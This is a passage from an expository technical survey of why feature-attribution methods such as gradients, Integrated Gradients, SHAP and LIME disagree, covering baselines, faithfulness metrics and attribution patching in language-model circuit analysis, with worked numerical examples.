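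The measures also differ in what they give for two rankings that have nothing to do with each other. A feature in one random top $k$ has a probability of $k/p$ of being in the other, and a probability of $1/p$ of having the same rank there. So the values to expect by chance are

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{k}{p}, \qquad \text{rank agreement} = \frac{1}{p}$$

The chance value is 0 for rank correlation and one half for pairwise rank agreement, regardless of the number of features. Krishna and colleagues do not adjust their results for chance, so some look better or worse than they are.

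### Results for tables, texts and images

Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods: the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, IG, LIME and KernelSHAP. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on each of two tabular datasets. They also trained an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, to sort AG News articles by topic. For images, they used an existing ResNet-18 classifier trained on ImageNet. They increased the number of samples for the sampling-based methods until the attributions stopped changing noticeably, so sampling error should account for little of the disagreement on the small tabular datasets.

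One of the tables, which has seven features, comes from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. For the neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in closer to opposite order than the same order. This shows that negative correlations can occur with almost any pair of methods, but not that they are typical, because "multiple" could still be a small share of the roughly 1,500 defendants in the test set.

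Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad throughout, as did gradient times input with IG. Agreement was consistently weaker between methods from different pairs. This split matches a difference in their formulas. The gradient and SmoothGrad give slopes, while gradient times input and IG multiply a slope by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline, respectively.

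Feature agreement on COMPAS was among the higher scores, but it could hardly be low when comparing the top five of seven features. Any two sets of five share at least three features, and random rankings would score 0.71 on average. Krishna and colleagues treat anything below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement, so two methods could pass that test while agreeing barely more than chance. The fall in rank agreement as $k$ grows is more informative. Chance cannot explain it, because random rankings of $p$ features would average $1/p$ at every $k$. The methods agree more about the top feature than about lower-ranked ones.

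Disagreement was often stronger on the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features describing 1,000 loan applicants. Rank agreement was lower there than on COMPAS for both the logistic regression and the neural network. Some of that drop occurs because having more features lowers the agreement expected by chance, from 0.14 to 0.05. Krishna and colleagues later added tables with 54 and 128 features and compared all four datasets by rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance values don't depend on the number of features. By those measures, disagreement did not change drastically between 7 and 128 features, although LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest table. Having more features does not by itself seem to make the methods disagree more.

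The methods disagreed more on the news articles than on the tables. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, and found that rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Chance would give about 0.02, so the methods share some information about how the words rank, but not much. The gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61, against a chance value of 0.25. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27, and KernelSHAP's was 0.11. Sampling error may partly explain KernelSHAP's low figure, since it used 500 altered copies of each text and a text of 44 words has about 18 trillion subsets.

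LIME and KernelSHAP agreed more closely on images than in any of the other experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. IG and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 on the same images. However, LIME and KernelSHAP scored superpixels, which are whole regions of an image, while IG and SmoothGrad scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues infer that the level of detail may strongly affect agreement. But they did not measure either pair at both levels, so the difference could also come from the choice of methods.

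A simple calculation shows how large the effect of detail could be. Suppose that two methods give every pixel in a region the same true signal plus independent noise, and that their pixel values have an ordinary correlation of $\rho$. Averaging over $n$ pixels leaves the signal alone and shrinks the noise, so the correlation between the region averages is

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

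With $\rho = 0.001$ and regions of 10,000 pixels, about a fifth of a standard ResNet input, this gives 0.91. Real attribution maps may not follow this model, but a pixel correlation near zero does not prove that two maps highlight different objects, which are what people usually look for in such maps. Someone reading the value of a single pixel, however, would get unrelated answers from IG and SmoothGrad.

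### Transformers and language models

Neely, Schouten and colleagues compared attribution methods on two text models in *Order in the Court* (2021), a year before Krishna and colleagues' study. The models were a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. The researchers trained both on two sentiment datasets and three datasets of sentence pairs, where the task is, for example, to decide whether one sentence contradicts the other. They explained 500 predictions for each dataset.

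The agreement measure was Kendall's $\tau$, which equals twice the pairwise rank agreement, minus one, if there are no ties. A $\tau$ of 0 means two methods order half of the word pairs alike, as random rankings would. Without comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant, the average $\tau$ was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. The DistilBERT average means two methods ordered only about 55 per cent of word pairs the same way.

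DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer, and Grad-SHAP is a SHAP approximation that builds on IG. Here are the averages over the five datasets for some of the pairs.

| Pair | $\tau$, BiLSTM | $\tau$, DistilBERT | Word pairs in the same order, DistilBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME and IG | 0.39 | 0.17 | 59% |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.08 | 54% |
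| IG and DeepLIFT | 0.53 | 0.11 | 56% |
| IG and Grad-SHAP | 0.82 | 0.48 | 74% |
| Attention weights and IG | 0.17 | 0.13 | 56% |

Even IG and Grad-SHAP, two closely related methods, rank a quarter of the word pairs in opposite orders on the transformer. DistilBERT was the more accurate model on every dataset, so poor training does not explain the difference between the models. But two models are too few to tell whether the transformer architecture or some other difference lowers agreement.

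Neely and colleagues criticized the practice of judging an attribution method by its correlation with other methods, but did not conclude that the methods themselves were bad. Jain and Wallace started this practice in 2019, when they argued that attention weights do not explain a model's predictions, partly because the weights correlated poorly with other importance scores. Later researchers cited a higher correlation with some established method as evidence that their own method was faithful. Neely and colleagues object that this assumes a single ideal ranking of the inputs. If two words together create a contradiction, there may be no fact about which of them matters more, and several rankings may be equally faithful. They accept that low agreement still means users cannot treat the methods as interchangeable.

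More recent measurements on transformers vary widely. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) reports a $\tau$ of about 0.45 between attention and gradient times input, but values near zero or below for LIME. The paper's explanation is that LIME scores whole words, while the other methods score the smaller pieces into which the model splits them. The same problem arises when comparing superpixels with pixels. Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol for investigating disagreements, which starts by checking that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail. The protocol also compares each method with a run that uses more samples, which would help determine whether KernelSHAP's low scores on the news articles were noise.

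Methods may also disagree more on difficult inputs. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, ran SHAP, LIME, occlusion, gradient times input and an attention-based method on a transformer that sorts medical abstracts into five categories. They compared each method's top 20 tokens using the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. This is stricter than feature agreement, since two lists that share half their entries score one third rather than one half. The methods agreed well in clearly defined categories, where the model was accurate, and much less in the general category, which it often got wrong. Five categories are weak evidence of a trend, but if the pattern holds, the methods would disagree most on the predictions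 that an auditor most needs to examine.

Attributions for features inside a model can agree more closely. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used IG, another gradient method and SHAP to score 116 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Rank correlations between the methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. No method's scores correlated above 0.04 with the weights of a probe, a small classifier trained on the same features, even though a large weight might seem to indicate importance.

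For large language models, the choice of method can change the answer to a research question. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, wanted to know whether a model's written explanation relies on the same words of the prompt as its answer did. They computed attributions for the answer and for the explanation, once with LIME and once with a version of IG, and measured how similar the two sets were. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the results were:

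| Similarity between answer and explanation | LIME | IG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.14 | 0.02 |

By rank correlation, the explanations look far more consistent with the answers under IG than under LIME. By cosine similarity, which also depends on the sizes of the attributions, they look more consistent under LIME. The two methods ran on slightly different implementations of the model, with accuracies of 87 and 83 per cent, so different answers may account for a small part of the gap. Admoni and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to make their explanations more consistent. The gains carried over to other subjects, but there was little improvement when consistency was measured with the other attribution method.

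### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues ran a separate online study to find out what people do when methods conflict. Of the 25 participants, 13 were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers and 12 worked in industry. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network, and they judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68 per cent of cases. The researchers picked the examples, so this figure doesn't estimate how often explanations disagree on ordinary predictions. According to the main text, the examples had high disagreement, but according to the appendix, the researchers chose the ones that maximised the rank correlation, which would favour agreement.

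When two methods disagreed, participants could choose either one or answer "it depends", and they answered "it depends" 38 per cent of the time. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements in which it appeared and gradient times input in 7.0 per cent. The most common reasons they gave had little to do with the question the explanation was meant to answer. About a third of the reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was, another third concerned whether the explanation matched the participant's intuition, and 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data.

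These are weak grounds for trusting SHAP, which performed close to chance in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, even on tabular data. Choosing the explanation that matches one's intuition is even riskier for auditors, because they are looking for behaviour that nobody expected. If a model relied on the postcode, for example, they would discard the explanation that showed it.

Nineteen participants also described what they did at work, and 14 of them had encountered disagreements between methods. Seven of those 14 used a personal rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software, and five had no way of resolving the disagreement. These 12 people make up the study's best-known figure, 86 per cent. Krishna and colleagues present it in their introduction as a share of all the participants, but it is a share of the 14 who had encountered disagreements.

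The remaining two would have used a metric of how faithful each explanation is to the model. That is more principled, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are many such metrics and the user still has to pick one.

One participant who answered "it depends" gave a better reason than any of these. They said the choice depended on whether one wanted to compare the defendant with a baseline individual or to understand how the model behaves very close to the input. IG and SHAP are designed for the first purpose and the gradient for the second, so either of them can conflict with the gradient without any method being wrong.

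## Why the methods disagree and what that shows

Attribution methods can disagree even on a model as simple as $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. Suppose a bank's model outputs 1 for an applicant who has both a steady income and collateral, and 0 otherwise. An applicant with both has the input $(1,1)$, and the baseline is $(0,0)$.

The gradient is $(1,1)$, and occlusion, which removes one feature from the input, also gives $(1,1)$. The reverse test starts at the baseline and restores one feature, but the output stays at 0, so it gives $(0,0)$. IG and SHAP both give $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. For IG, the slope at the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the path is $\alpha$ for each feature, which averages to one half. For SHAP, the feature that is switched on second gets all the credit, and each feature is second in half of the orders.

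All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. The removal effect is relevant to an applicant who has both assets and may lose one. The restoration effect, which is zero, is relevant to someone who has neither and is thinking of acquiring one.

IG and SHAP cannot distinguish this model from two others that behave quite differently:

| Value for each feature | $x_1 x_2$ (both needed) | $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ (each counts half) | $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ (either is enough) |
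| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient at (1,1) | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| IG | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| SHAP | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Removing it from the input | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Restoring it from the baseline | 0 | ½ | 1 |

With two features, the SHAP value is the average of the removal and restoration effects, which is one half in every column. The difference between the two effects measures how strongly the features interact. It is 1, 0 and −1 in the three columns, so it distinguishes the models.

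### Eight methods as linear approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain such disagreements by showing that eight popular methods all fit a linear model $g$ to the original model $f$ around the input $x$. Each method alters the input at random and picks the linear model with the smallest average loss:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

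Here $\xi$ is the random alteration, its distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ defines the neighbourhood, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$. The attributions are the coefficients of $g^*$. The methods differ only in their choice of neighbourhood and loss.

| Method | How it alters the input | What the linear model imitates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Adds noise that shrinks to zero | Slopes |
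| SmoothGrad | Adds noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Adds noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Scales all features by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| IG | Scales all features by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Sets random features to zero, with more weight on copies near the input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Sets random features to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
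| Occlusion | Sets one feature to zero | Drop in output |

The methods that fit gradients do so by averaging them, because the vector with the smallest average squared distance to a collection of gradients is their mean. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input gives SmoothGrad, and averaging them over scaled copies gives IG. The multiplication by the input in IG appears because Han and colleagues take the gradients with respect to the scaling factors.

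The table assumes a baseline of zero, but it extends to other baselines if every feature is measured from the chosen baseline. Occlusion fits the scheme less neatly because its linear model approximates the drop in output rather than the output itself. DeepLIFT falls outside the scheme because it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function.

Krishna and colleagues found that some pairs of methods agree strongly. The framework explains this agreement, because the two methods in each pair alter the input in the same way and both approximate the model's slopes.

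In the product example, the gradient corresponds to the linear model $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, once one adds the constant that makes it correct at the input. This model is right at $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ but gives −1 instead of 0 at $(0,0)$. IG and SHAP correspond to $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, which is right at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and off by one half at the other two corners. No linear model can be right at all four. Any linear $g$ satisfies

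$$g(0,0) - g(1,0) - g(0,1) + g(1,1) = 0$$

whereas the same sum for $x_1 x_2$ is 1. The four errors must account for this difference, so at least one of them is ¼ or larger.

Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the worst-case loss of the best possible linear model over all inputs:

$$d = \min_{g} \max_{x'} \; \ell(f, g, x')$$

Even if an explanation has a loss of at most $\epsilon$ everywhere in one neighbourhood of $x$, its loss reaches at least $d$ somewhere in another neighbourhood of $x$. In the proof, this second neighbourhood is the straight line from $x$ to the input where the explanation's loss is largest. The largest loss on the line is therefore the explanation's largest loss anywhere, which is at least $d$. For the product on the unit square, with squared error and a constant term allowed, $d$ is $\tfrac{1}{16}$.

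The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood is chosen after the explanation is fixed, and it may extend far from the input, into a region the user doesn't care about. If $f$ is linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem imposes no constraint. The theorem also doesn't imply that any two methods in common use will disagree. It does show that we can't search for the best explanation without specifying which changes to the input it should describe.

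### A rule for choosing a method

Han and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing among the eight methods. If the model being explained is linear, the method should be able to recover it exactly under some setting of the method's noise. With continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other five fail because they return each weight times its feature. In the earlier example of $3x_1 + 2x_2$ at $(2,1)$, these five return $(6,2)$ instead of $(3,2)$. IG and gradient times input would pass without the multiplication by the input. For yes-or-no features, Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. For features with several discrete values, they advise designing a new method because none of the eight is suitable.

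This rule assumes that the weights are the right answer, but a loan officer who wants to know how much each feature added compared with zero needs $(6,2)$. It also tests methods only on linear models, where one can convert either answer into the other by multiplying or dividing by the input. The hard choices arise on non-linear models, for which Han and colleagues advise choosing the neighbourhood that suits the context.

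In their experiments, the methods that did best depended on the neighbourhood. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They then altered the features that each method had ranked lowest, which should barely change the output if the ranking is good. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, IG and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A researcher who reports only one of these tests therefore largely determines which methods look best by choosing that test.

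### The choice of baseline

For methods that use a baseline, changing the baseline changes the question being answered. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, Sarpong and Commey replace the baseline $(0,0)$ with $(1,0)$, and IG's attribution changes from $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ to $(0,1)$. The applicant is now compared with someone who has an income but no collateral, so collateral explains the whole difference. Researchers who patch activations face a similar choice when they pick a counterfactual prompt.

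A baseline of zero can hide an important feature, even though zero often seems neutral. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is also 0, IG gives this feature an attribution of zero, although such a level would be fatal. Gradient times input gives the black ball no attribution for the same reason, and IG with any single-colour baseline gives no attribution to pixels of that colour.

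Sturmfels and colleagues consider several alternatives for images, and each has a drawback:

- The valid image furthest from the input is never blind to a colour, but it contains a great deal of information about the input, so it hardly represents missing information.
- A blurred copy favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.
- Random noise may happen to match some pixels, which then get almost no attribution.
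- Averaging over many training images reduces this blindness, but needs more samples to converge.

They compared these baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images by removing the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the score fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so the result again depended on how well the method matched the test. They did not conclude which baseline is best.

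Judging the maps by eye is no safer. In another of their examples, the brightness of the top left corner of each image encoded the correct digit, and the network relied heavily on that corner. The attributions correctly highlighted the corner, but a simple edge detector produced a map that looked more sensible because it traced the digit. An auditor who preferred the edge detector's map would miss the spurious feature.

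The freedom to choose a baseline can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest giving a refused applicant a baseline that matches her on everything she cannot change, such as age. IG and SHAP then assign zero to those features and divide the whole difference in output among the features she can change. She still cannot tell from the attributions whether a small change in one of those features would help.

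### Which Shapley value

The product example also shows that methods called "SHAP" can give different attributions for the same model and input. Suppose half of the bank's past applicants had both income and collateral, and the other half had neither. With a single baseline of $(0,0)$, each feature gets ½. If the baseline is a past applicant drawn at random, half of the draws are identical to the current applicant and contribute nothing, so each feature gets ¼. If each feature's baseline value comes from a separately drawn past applicant, the baseline can also be a mixed case such as $(1,0)$, and each feature gets ⅜. Sundararajan and Najmi use this model to show that the last two versions differ. All three versions satisfy completeness, but their attributions have different totals because the average output on the baseline is 0, ½ and ¼ respectively.

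The conditional form, which fills in missing features with values typical of similar examples, can also give credit to features the model never uses. If no past applicant shares any of the current applicant's exact values, any one of her features identifies her in the data, so the first feature revealed accounts for the whole difference in output. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature an equal share. Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features, seven of which have a weight of zero. Conditional SHAP, computed directly from the training data, gave non-zero attributions to all seven. Treating nearby values as equal makes the problem less severe, but the attributions then depend on how close values must be to count as equal.

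Supporters of the conditional form have a serious objection to the marginal one. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, says the marginal form creates unrealistic inputs that can make its values misleading when features depend strongly on each other. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that single-baseline and marginal SHAP emphasize the algebra of the model too much and the statistics of the data too little. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports an argument that only the conditional form is consistent with the axioms of probability. But the conditional distribution is usually unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges, so users have to estimate it, and different estimates can give different attributions.

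The emphasis on the model's algebra helps the auditor, who wants to know what the model uses. Conditional SHAP is better suited to someone who wants to know how much a prediction of an applicant's score would change if her income became known. The consistency argument may show that conditional SHAP describes such predictions correctly, but it does not show that every user is asking about them.

Even with the same single baseline, IG and SHAP can differ. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$ with a baseline of zero, IG gives $(180, 36)$ and SHAP gives $(170, 46)$. Sundararajan and Najmi show that each method is the only one that satisfies a particular list of axioms, and that the two lists differ in one axiom. IG's list requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values whenever the output depends only on their sum, which explains the ratio of 5 to 1. SHAP's list instead requires that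 raising a feature never lowers its attribution if the output never falls as that feature rises.

IG violates the second requirement in the earlier example of a bank that lends the smaller of two limits. With a collateral limit of 3, raising the income limit from 1 to 4 increases the loan from 1 to 3. Yet IG's attribution for income falls from 1 to 0, because collateral is now the smaller limit all along the path. SHAP's rises from ½ to 1½.

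Sundararajan and Najmi also find a gap in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem. Switching the features in one fixed order, instead of averaging over all orders, satisfies completeness, consistency and the condition on missing features too. For $x_1 x_2$, switching $x_1$ first gives the attributions $(0,1)$. The theorem must also require that interchangeable features receive equal attributions.

### When a disagreement is informative

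Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Otherwise, they say, it reflects the methods' settings. Their protocol therefore compares the methods' value functions and baselines, in addition to checking outputs, level of detail and sampling error. A disagreement counts as substantive only if none of these checks explains it.

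The protocol is sensible, although Sarpong and Commey propose it without testing it. It would exclude many disagreements reported in practice, such as those between the gradient and KernelSHAP, which compute different quantities.

However, the principle behind it is too strict. Two methods that share all four choices and run without error will usually be the same method, so their results will rarely differ. Disagreement between methods that differ in a known way can also reveal something about the model. If feature $j$ does not interact with the others, the model has the form $f_j(x_j) + h(\text{the rest})$. With a common single baseline $b$, IG, SHAP, removal and restoration must all give feature $j$ the value $f_j(x_j) - f_j(b_j)$. If exact calculations give feature $j$ different values, it must interact with at least one other feature. In the lending example, both calculations are free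 of error, but IG gives $(1,0)$ and SHAP gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so the two limits must interact.

The converse fails. IG and SHAP agree on $x_1 x_2$ even though its features interact, so their agreement does not rule out an interaction.

Methods can also agree because they all miss the same effect. Take $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ at $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0. The output is 0 at both points, so IG, SHAP, occlusion and LIME all attribute zero to the feature, although the output reaches 1 halfway between them. Han and colleagues use functions of this kind to argue that setting features to zero is an unreliable way to study continuous inputs. The gradient is $-\pi$, which shows that the output depends on the feature. For the patient with a blood sugar of 0, gradient times input also gives zero.

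Methods that examine the model only near the input can share a different weakness. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the model may be a polynomial of any degree, its gradient at $x$ is compatible with any labels at any finite number of other points. The gradient and SmoothGrad could therefore agree closely and both be uninformative about an applicant who lives across town and has half the income.

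The proof of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem uses models on which all complete and linear methods agree exactly, so the theorem does not explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless cite it as proof that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable.

### Averaging and voting

One response to disagreement is to combine the methods by averaging their attributions or voting on the sign or the top features. Averaging makes sense when the results differ only because of random error. Ten runs of KernelSHAP with different random samples estimate the same quantity, so their mean is usually a better estimate than a single run. Averaging over baselines can also make sense if the user wants to compare the applicant with a whole population. But as Sturmfels and colleagues point out, the user then has to choose a distribution instead of a single baseline, which may only postpone the problem.

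Averaging different methods is harder to justify. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its gradient by 1,000 and leaves its SHAP value unchanged, so an average of the two depends on the unit. Averaging their rankings doesn't solve this, because the unit can also change where income ranks by gradient.

Even when the units match, averaging the scores can lose the information in their disagreement. In the three models at the start of this section, removal and restoration together showed whether the applicant needed both assets or only one. Their average is one half in all three models, so it doesn't show this.

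A vote is also unreliable because the methods are not independent. Five of the eight methods in Han and colleagues' framework compare the input with zero, and the other three describe the model's behavior near the input. If the methods within each group agreed, the first group would win every vote, even when the applicant was asking about a small change. Adding more variants of SHAP would only increase that group's majority.

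A disagreement is more useful as a guide to which inputs to test. For the product, the gradient's linear model predicts an output of 0 at $(1,0)$, while the linear model given by IG and SHAP predicts ½. Running the actual model once on $(1,0)$ gives 0, so the output would be 0 if the applicant lost her collateral. The gradient isn't the better method in general, since its prediction is wrong at $(0,0)$.

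### Measures of faithfulness also disagree

One could also choose the explanation that scores highest on faithfulness to the model, but measures of faithfulness conflict too. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found that they disagree on explanations for tabular classifiers. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

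Two of these measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, evaluate a chosen set of features. Sufficiency is the drop in output when the model is given only that set, so a smaller drop is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the set is removed, so a larger drop is better. For example, the score $0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2x_3$ equals 1 at $(1,1,1)$. With missing features set to zero, keeping only $x_1$ lowers the score to 0.4 and keeping only $x_2$ lowers it to 0, so $x_1$ is better by sufficiency. Removing $x_1$ lowers the score by 0.4 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 0.6, so $x_2$ is better by comprehensiveness.

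The third measure, infidelity, is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict how the output will change under a set of alterations. Its ranking of two attributions can reverse when the alterations change. For $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, removing one feature at a time gives the attribution $(1,1)$ an infidelity of 0 and the attribution $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ an infidelity of ¼. Removing both features at once gives the attribution $(1,1)$ an infidelity of 1 and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ an infidelity of 0.

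*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes ranking faithfulness measures by how often they score the more faithful of two explanations higher. This requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful, and Shanklin and colleagues describe the comparison as one between faithful and random explanations. A measure could pass that test without helping anyone choose between IG and SHAP.

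Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflicts to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They argue that the setting has to justify these choices. They examine the notices that US lenders must send to refused applicants, listing the principal reasons for the decision. One US bank has proposed ranking possible notices of a fixed length by their mean contribution under single-baseline SHAP. Shanklin and colleagues find that the notice's purpose and legal form support some of the choices in this procedure but leave others unresolved.

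## Attribution patching and its errors

Circuit researchers also must choose a baseline and a set of changes when they divide a language model's output among its internal components. Their most direct tool is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, explains it with two prompts for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer becomes "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). The metric is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

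The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. She then runs one prompt again and overwrites a single activation with its value from the other prompt. The activation might be the output of one attention head, a unit that copies information between words. If the metric changes a lot, that head carries information about which name is the answer.

This is occlusion with a baseline from another prompt. Nanda warns that the direction of the swap matters, as it did for the product $x_1 x_2$, where removing a feature changed the output and restoring one did not. Patching also misses whatever the two prompts share. A component that recognises names may behave identically on both prompts and so score zero, even if the model could not do the task without it. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found many variants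 of the technique in the literature and little consensus on which to use.

Each patch needs its own run of the model. For one prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

### A gradient in place of many runs

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all these effects from one gradient. Let $a$ be an activation in the run being patched, $a'$ its value on the other prompt, and $M(a)$ the metric as a function of that activation alone. Then

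$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla M(a)$$

The attribution patching estimate is gradient times input, with the input measured from $a'$ and the sign reversed because patching measures the change from the input to the baseline. Estimating the effect of every component takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation about 30,000-fold when testing every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

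Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores each edge by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient, taking the absolute value and averaging over prompt pairs. It keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

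The estimate can fail badly when the metric is not linear. For the saturated function $M(a) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$ and a swap that moves $a$ from 2 to 0, activation patching gives −1, but attribution patching gives 0 because it uses the gradient at 2. Using the gradient at 0 instead gives −2, and averaging the gradient over the path from 2 to 0, as IG does, gives exactly −1.

To compare these scores when several components change, let $t_i$ be the fraction of the way component $i$ has moved from its clean value to its corrupted value, and let $F(t)$ be the metric. As *How To Do Patching Fast* shows for edges, attribution patching gives the slope of $F$ at $t = 0$. Let $v_i$ denote moving only component $i$ fully to its corrupted value, and let $\mathbf{1}$ denote moving every component fully. The last column gives each activation's score for the metric $a_1 a_2$ when the clean values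 are $(1,1)$ and the corrupted values are $(0,0)$.

| Score of component $i$ | Formula | Saturated function | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation patching | $F(v_i) - F(0)$ | −1 | −1 |
| Attribution patching | $\partial_i F(0)$ | 0 | −1 |
| Path average, one component moves | $\int_0^1 \partial_i F(\alpha v_i)\, d\alpha$ | −1 | −1 |
| Path average, all components move | $\int_0^1 \partial_i F(\alpha \mathbf{1})\, d\alpha$ | −1 | −½ |

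If only one component moves, the path average equals the activation patching result for every smooth function, because integrating the slope gives the total change. If all the components move, each one's score also depends on the others' values along the path. For the product, the path average gives IG's equal split, which differs from the effect of swapping either component by itself.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which moves the whole input. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the score is

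$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $e$ and $e'$ are the prompts' embeddings, the vectors that represent their words. The gradients come from runs on $m$ blends of the two prompts. Internal activations do not generally move in a straight line when the embeddings do, so the score can differ from activation patching even when there is only one component. Suppose that $e$ goes from 1 to 0, that the component computes $a = e^2$, and that the metric is $a^2$. Swapping $a$ changes the metric by −1. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $2e^2$, which averages two thirds along the path, so EAP-IG gives −⅔ with many steps. That is still better than EAP's −2. On real models, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that EAP-IG did not consistently estimate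 single patches more accurately than EAP.

Other versions blend internal activations. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses IG this way to score features that sparse autoencoders extracted from a language model. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer language model, partially applies every edge's patch at once and averages the gradients. A score called "integrated gradients" may therefore describe one swap or many simultaneous ones.

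### Which premises of the theorem hold

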